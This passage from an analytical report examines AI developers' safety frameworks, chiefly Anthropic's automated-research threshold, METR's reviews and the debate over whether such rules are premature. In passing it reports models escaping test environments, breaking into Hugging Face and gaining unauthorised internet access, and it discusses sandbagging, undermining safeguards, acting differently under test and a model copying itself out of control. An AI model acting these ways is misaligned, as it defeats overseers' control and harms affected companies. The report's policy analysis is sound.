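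The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around METR's later estimate of the speedup as about 1.3 to 3. Nobody could distinguish 1.97 from 2 with that much uncertainty, so it would be silly to treat the first as safe and the second as dangerous. An FAA official can count engine shutdowns and divide by hours flown, but a developer measuring its own acceleration has to estimate how fast its models are improving and how fast they would have improved without AI. It can never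 observe the second rate directly.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

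METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Their main finding, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the increase came from AI itself.

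This was an unusually deep outside review, but readers can't verify METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but it had less freedom in an October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it removed nothing. METR takes donations and refuses payment for its work, but it depends on AI companies for access.

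Ajeya Cotra (2026) went further in a personal article, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She also argued that researchers must get much more than twice as much done to double the pace of progress.

Anthropic's own example shows why. In it, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly improvement into an 81-fold one. If computing power still only triples, the developer must get 27 times as much out of each unit of it instead of the usual three, which amounts to three normal years of software progress in one. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and estimates that software progress would need to be two to three times as fast as usual.

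Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance does not give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so making software progress two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speedup. She raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12. The model is very simple and people may overrate their own productivity, but the argument suggests that this "early warning" arrives quite late, since researchers could be working several times as fast before the threshold is met.

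The measurements come late too, since the research behind the new models is already finished by the time benchmark scores show that progress has accelerated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic dealt with the delay by relying partly on forecasts. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner compares this with a second amendment, filed on November 10, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had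 said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.

These two statements can both be true, because Anthropic's policy counts the acceleration the company expects as well as what it has observed. Acting on a forecast is better than waiting for a measurement that would arrive too late, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR said it was not allowed to discuss forecasts for future models, and the filing does not name the models Anthropic had in mind or give the amount of acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

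Anthropic also has mixed incentives. A company selling shares has reason to disclose risks because hiding them can get it into legal trouble. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that AI that improves AI is central to Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Boeing wanted to sell more twin-engine planes but did not want engine shutdowns, whereas Anthropic is trying to bring about the acceleration that counts as a warning under its own threshold.

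Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep central records of critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment and its safeguards more thoroughly. In the November filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

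Anthropic revised its policy repeatedly as its models approached these thresholds. The table covers the changes up to May 2026. The descriptions and reasons come mostly from Anthropic, which keeps a public log, but the judgments about whether a change tightened or loosened the policy are this report's own.

| Version | Main changes | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Set the first thresholds and promised to pause if safeguards fell behind | Starting point | To prepare for risks that did not exist yet |
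| 2.0, October 2024 | Extended the time between rounds of tests from three months to six | Loosened | Rushed tests are worse at drawing out a model's abilities |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs with moderate resources; split the AI research threshold in two; promised to review thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Mostly tightened | To clarify which abilities need more than third-level safeguards |
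| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring third-level security to protect against sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state | Loosened | None in the log, which calls the change minor |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review | Loosened and tightened | Thresholds were ambiguous, governments had done little, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone |
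| 3.1, early April 2026 | Explained that the AI research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity; said Anthropic could still choose to pause | Clarified | Readers had pointed out ambiguities |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened | None in the log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the way Anthropic updates its assessments between reports | Unclear | To match the feared harm more closely |

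Some of the early rules were more exact than anyone's knowledge justified. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin so that tests would give warning before developers scaled a model up another sixfold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide this margin and could not confidently predict it with its methods. The rule was a minor case of premature codification, because it contained a number that nobody could reliably measure. Anthropic also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged that none of these lapses posed much risk, but it was reviewing its own compliance.

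The change in May 2025 is harder to defend because Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first had to meet it. By the signs described earlier, this timing suggests that Anthropic acted more out of convenience than because it had learned something. It may still be reasonable to leave protection against a skilled employee, or one working for a foreign government, to a higher level of security, because such protection is difficult.

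The AI research threshold also changed as Anthropic got closer to it. Version 3.0 described a doubling relative to the progress of 2018 to 2024. The July 2026 version replaced this with the two comparisons described earlier. These better isolate the effect of AI, but requiring Anthropic to double its fastest earlier pace could also make the threshold harder to reach. The change does not seem to have let the company avoid the threshold for long, since it decided in November that it had met the new version.

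The most important revision was dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic's main argument was that less careful competitors would carry on if it paused, but it also said that no company could achieve some of the safeguards alone. For example, a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft found that defending against the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

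That last decision was right, and GovAI had a point in preferring an honest limit to a promise Anthropic would break. But Anthropic made the original promise for exactly the case in which it could not make a model safe. If adequate safeguards are impossible, that is also a reason not to build the model. Anthropic was not very open about the change. When it announced version 3.0, it explained at length why it wanted more realistic commitments, but never plainly said that it was removing the promise to pause.

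Critics have also objected to the position Anthropic took afterward. In June 2026 the company said it would slow down or pause only if rival developers verifiably did the same, which Tom's Hardware thought they obviously would not do. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and how much the company would sacrifice for safety. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down, while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. Amodei was asking for a joint slowdown, so this is not strictly hypocritical, but a company that waits for all its rivals to slow down may never have to do so itself.

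Developers have since shown that they can make smaller pauses alone. OpenAI interrupted training for two weeks in August without waiting for others to do the same, and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November. Both companies remained among the leaders. But a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a model altogether, which the original promise might eventually have required Anthropic to do.

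## Whether AI safety frameworks are premature or an early stage

AI developers wrote their thresholds before anyone was harmed in the ways they feared, and then found them hard to apply. Critics can take this as a sign that the developers wrote rules too early. Defenders can answer that most industries' first rules were rough and that somebody had to start. Other researchers think AI changes too fast for the usual kind of learning, or that developers should worry more about what happens when prevention fails.

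### The case for waiting

Most people who ask for more evidence are talking about laws, but their arguments also apply to thresholds that companies set for themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and criticizes several examples. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing regulation until people understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a milder position, asking for strong evidence only before governments commit heavily to a policy. Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, compared the debate about AI and human extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", as quoted in *Proposing the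 Conditional AI Safety Treaty*.

Critics have some support from history, because good safety rules have often followed many similar events. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of experience before it let a twin-engine airliner fly far from an airport. But rule-makers need such a long record mainly to set numbers. They can require an easy precaution or ban a practice people can do without after a single accident, as with the Model 299 checklist and the German ban on blasting in fertilizer.

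AI has no record of catastrophes on which to base such numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because nobody has past data to calibrate the estimate. They are right that nobody can calculate this risk from past cases, but the lack of catastrophes so far is not very reassuring.

Suppose developers have released 30 advanced models without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the risk per release could still be as high as about 10 percent (3/30). If the true risk were 5 percent, there would be about a one in five chance of 30 releases without a catastrophe. Developers would need 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, which would take a century at 30 releases a year.

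This calculation also assumes that the releases were alike, but models differ in capability. On one hacking exercise, an OpenAI model scored 27 percent in August 2025 and a newer one scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If only the last three of the 30 models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, only those three releases are evidence about the danger. Three safe releases are compatible with a risk of up to 63 percent per release, so they provide little evidence of safety, though they give no reason to think the risk is anywhere near that high.

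Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that killed its crew. Nine successes rule out only a failure risk above about 28 percent per mission, yet they contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

Critics can also point out that tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. A developer can still act on an unclear result. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning for each new model as though it could reach the High level. This works well when the precaution is cheap. A company may add a classifier after an ambiguous test, but it is much less likely to give up a profitable model.

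Rules can also give false comfort when their makers don't understand what causes the harm. The Hyderabad Commissions encouraged anesthetists to ignore the pulse, and OpenAI had rated the models that broke into Hugging Face below the level where its strictest rules applied. Casper and colleagues add that researchers produce less evidence about harms that are hard to measure, so policies based only on existing evidence will neglect those harms. Scrapping the frameworks would not make anyone pay more attention to those harms. Still, the risk of false comfort seems to be the critics' best point, because a company can easily mistake a passed test for proof that its model is safe.

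### The case for starting early

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the frameworks and later joined Anthropic, calls their promises if-then commitments, meaning that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a way to prepare for risks that models did not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argues for releasing early versions of risk management and improving them, as companies do with AI products.

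One reason to start early is that the frameworks mostly set out how companies will make decisions. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about laws. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information.

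Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind for AI, including registering models, having outsiders assess their risks and reporting incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the US only one. California has since required several in a law that Newsom signed a year after his veto.

Some people object that such measures are a burden and could lead to much stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers had already promised to take some of the most demanding measures, and that if stricter laws follow, it will be because the new information persuaded lawmakers. That is a good answer, though somebody still has to be able to judge the risk assessments.

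The argument also makes a stronger case for legal duties than for voluntary frameworks, because companies have reasons not to write down what worries them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help someone who sues the company.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest deciding how specific to make each legal requirement by asking how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how well companies' interests match the public's. They conclude that requirements to have a safety framework or to test models for dangerous abilities should stay fairly abstract for now. Reporting requirements can be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information to ask for and companies may want to withhold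 it. The recent state laws fit this advice well, since they set exact deadlines for reporting incidents but no capability thresholds.

Schuett and colleagues expect AI rules to become more specific over time, but they point out that US nuclear rules went the other way. Regulators began with specific requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and which many people found too burdensome. From the 1990s they moved toward broader principles, so a vague rule is not necessarily an early version of a precise one.

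Abstract rules also depend on close supervision, because developers' interests differ from the public's. Much of that supervision does not exist yet. Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that AI has no single body positioned to form an expert consensus. Anesthesiologists had such a body, which turned Harvard's standard into a national one in under two years.

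Defenders can also say that early rules in other fields were provisional. The NIH's first rules for gene-splicing were partly guesswork, and the NIH later relaxed them. But those rules improved because biologists tested the guesses and the NIH had the power to act on the results. The nuclear industry had a similar chance to learn from the near miss at Davis-Besse and did not take it. People also tend to remember the rough early rules that became good ones, which may make starting early look wiser than it usually is.

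The frameworks seem to have changed what companies do, as when Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons and OpenAI held Astra back. But both companies have also taken precautions that no threshold required, so it is hard to know what they would have done without the frameworks. Anthropic also promised to pause, but dropped the promise before it ever had to keep it. The thresholds probably brought forward some of the less burdensome precautions, but nobody has shown that they prevented any harm.

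The possibility of an irreversible disaster is a further reason to write rules before anyone knows enough to write them well. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues that the rules have to be in place beforehand because one technical breakthrough might bring human-level AI within months. It notes that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also recommended if-then commitments. LeCun's comparison no longer works well, since nobody had a turbojet in 1920, while AI models have now broken into real companies' computers. Those break-ins are still far less serious than human extinction.

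This argument shows that somebody should prepare, but not that the present frameworks are good preparation. It also conflicts with the plan to improve the frameworks by trial and error, because some mistakes might be irreversible.

### Whether lessons from one model apply to the next

Collman, Rogero and Brewer develop this objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though they speak only for themselves. They say that sound risk management typically takes a new industry decades of trial and error. Companies mass-produced cars for more than 50 years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Society could tolerate that delay because car crashes will not end civilization, but the researchers believe that advanced AI could.

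They also think tests of today's models do little to predict the behavior of much smarter ones. In their view, steps like those in OpenAI's framework will "mostly increase our understanding of the past". They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025, and the companies have since revised some of them.

Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking into a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid stepping on those they still cannot detect. The frameworks Collman and colleagues reviewed do best at the first task and largely leave out the last. For example, a developer might base a threshold on the minimum set of abilities someone would need to make a biological weapon. But a model might provide enough help through deep knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or skill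 at planning and delegating, and the developer cannot know that it has thought of every route. The developer's tests also give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Under one proposal, AI companies should estimate the total risk they are creating, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and say how much risk they are willing to accept. If the estimate exceeds that level, the company should stop or explain why it is continuing.

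The Reactor Safety Study shows how hard it would be to put numbers on AI risk. Its reviewers could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, even though engineers understood reactors much better than anyone understands AI. Collman and colleagues accept that the numbers might be guesses, but argue that stating the uncertainty would still let other people challenge a company's reasoning. That seems right, although a company that wants to continue could publish a reassuring guess that nobody could prove wrong.

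In their essay, they praise the oil industry for investigating near misses to turn unknown risks into documented ones. They do not reject comparisons with older industries, but they doubt that AI developers can learn in the same way before a disaster happens.

Whether AI safety frameworks are premature depends on what changes between models. Rules on instrument flying survived the switch from propellers to jets because jet engines did not change the clouds or the pilot's inner ear. A new model does not change the biology of a virus or the fact that a disconnected computer cannot reach the internet, but it may well differ from earlier models in what it tries to do and how well it hides this. Collman and colleagues are therefore more convincing about predicting a model's behavior than about protecting the things it might damage.

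### What happens when prevention fails

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that the frameworks give too little attention to coordinating a response after something goes wrong. Mengesha doubts that even 99 percent reliable prevention would be enough. If safeguards had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 30 independent serious threats, there would still be about a 26 percent chance that at least one got through.

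Mengesha describes several emergencies that the frameworks don't explicitly plan for. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, so nobody would know how dangerous it was. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. AI companies, cloud providers and governments would have to work out their responses together, possibly for the first time. Other fields have prepared for such coordination. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within set times, and nuclear operators use a common scale to describe incidents.

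People are also less willing to make sacrifices when they don't know what others will do. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could jointly pay to prevent a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold for disaster, even though everyone would have preferred to cooperate.

His remedy is a registry run by a public authority. For each imagined emergency, companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when they had said they would. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, regular practice exercises and someone to review the plans.

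Mengesha acknowledges that organizations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or prepare for the wrong emergencies. Rivals may also refuse to share sensitive information, and an authority without enforcement powers could not make anyone comply. He argues that starting now with an imperfect system is better than waiting for a perfect one, because people need practice working together. This is plausible, though nobody has tried the registry.

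Some coordination has begun on cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* lists coordination across government and industry as one of its aims, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. These efforts do not cover the emergencies involving several kinds of harm at once that Mengesha describes.

The failure to spread the warning from Davis-Besse supports his view that the gap is real. But better coordination would not solve the thresholds' measurement problems, because someone would still have to recognize that a model had become dangerous before acting on a plan. Coordination also helps most when a disaster develops slowly enough for people to intervene.

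### Which AI hazards are ready for rules

All of these positions treat AI frameworks more or less as one thing, although the frameworks cover some hazards that people understand much better than others. The table applies the five conditions for a written procedure to each hazard separately. The ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Condition | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Security of model testing | Automated AI research | Misaligned models |
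|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can recognize the hazard in advance | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Poorly |
| They know the cause | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Poorly |
| The prescribed act works | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Unknown | Partly |
| Results come back soon enough | Poorly | Mostly | Mostly | Poorly | Partly |
| The system stays similar | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
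| Verdict | Too early for an exact threshold, but not for cheap safeguards | An early stage; exact rules are possible but need frequent revision | Ready for exact rules | Too early for a numerical trigger, but not for outside measurement | Too early to certify a model as safe, but not to limit its access |

Specialists know a good deal about how people make biological weapons, but not which missing skill an AI model would need to supply. Laboratory trials are too slow to settle this, and attacks are too rare to show whether the safeguards work. An exact threshold for when a model becomes dangerous would therefore be premature. Developers can still block requests for help with weapons, because doing so is a fairly small burden and does not require knowing exactly how much a model would help. They can also set exact rules for checking that the blocking system is on and working. Such checks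 might have shortened the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

Developers can measure the hazard of cyber misuse more directly by having a model attack real software in a closed environment. They also know how the harm happens, since an attacker needs a flaw and a way to exploit it. Attacks are common enough for companies to learn from failures fairly quickly. OpenAI could make its Critical threshold more exact by specifying how many hardened systems, and of what kinds, a model must break into. But models and defenses both change quickly, so a number chosen this year may be useless the next. The safeguards are also imperfect, and limits on who can use a model's strongest abilities can hinder legitimate security work. These rules look like an early stage of codification, provided someone keeps revising them.

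The security of model testing is the hazard most ready for action rules, because developers have had several incidents to learn from. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in had also escaped from closed environments in other tests, without entering another company's systems. Anthropic's Mythos model had also gained internet access it was not supposed to have.

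The main precautions are clear enough to write down. Developers can cut off routes to the internet, limit a model's tools, monitor what it does and give staff the power to stop it. An outsider could check each one. In August OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside groups that run its riskier tests, and these controls could become the start of a common standard. Developers would have to retest the barriers with each new model, because a more capable one may find a way out that its predecessor did not find.

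A numerical trigger for automated AI research is premature because developers can measure how much AI speeds up their research only late and roughly. There is also no agreement on what they should do at a given speed. A process rule is more suitable. Developers could regularly give outside researchers access to internal data, as Anthropic did with METR, and publish an estimated range for the speedup with the assumptions behind it. Governments could require this now and leave open what speed should lead to a slowdown.

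Misaligned models are still a novel hazard because researchers cannot reliably predict which models will misbehave or why. When OpenAI introduced its current framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it was still developing ways to think about and test for models that deliberately underperform or undermine safeguards. Small incidents provide some feedback, but a more capable model that can tell when people are testing it may behave differently. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps, but Patience (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that such monitoring became harder with Astra.

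A short forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, shows how hard it is to write a threshold for misalignment. It imagines a 2020 rule requiring developers to pause if a model appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them. The post argues that companies should therefore pause, but it also says nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate, so the rule would not have specified when developers could safely resume.

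A rule that treats a model as aligned because it passed a set of tests would be premature. Developers can still limit a model's access to money, computer systems and its own safeguards without knowing why it might misbehave. But much of an AI agent's commercial value comes from letting it act without human approval, so these limits will cost companies more as their models improve.
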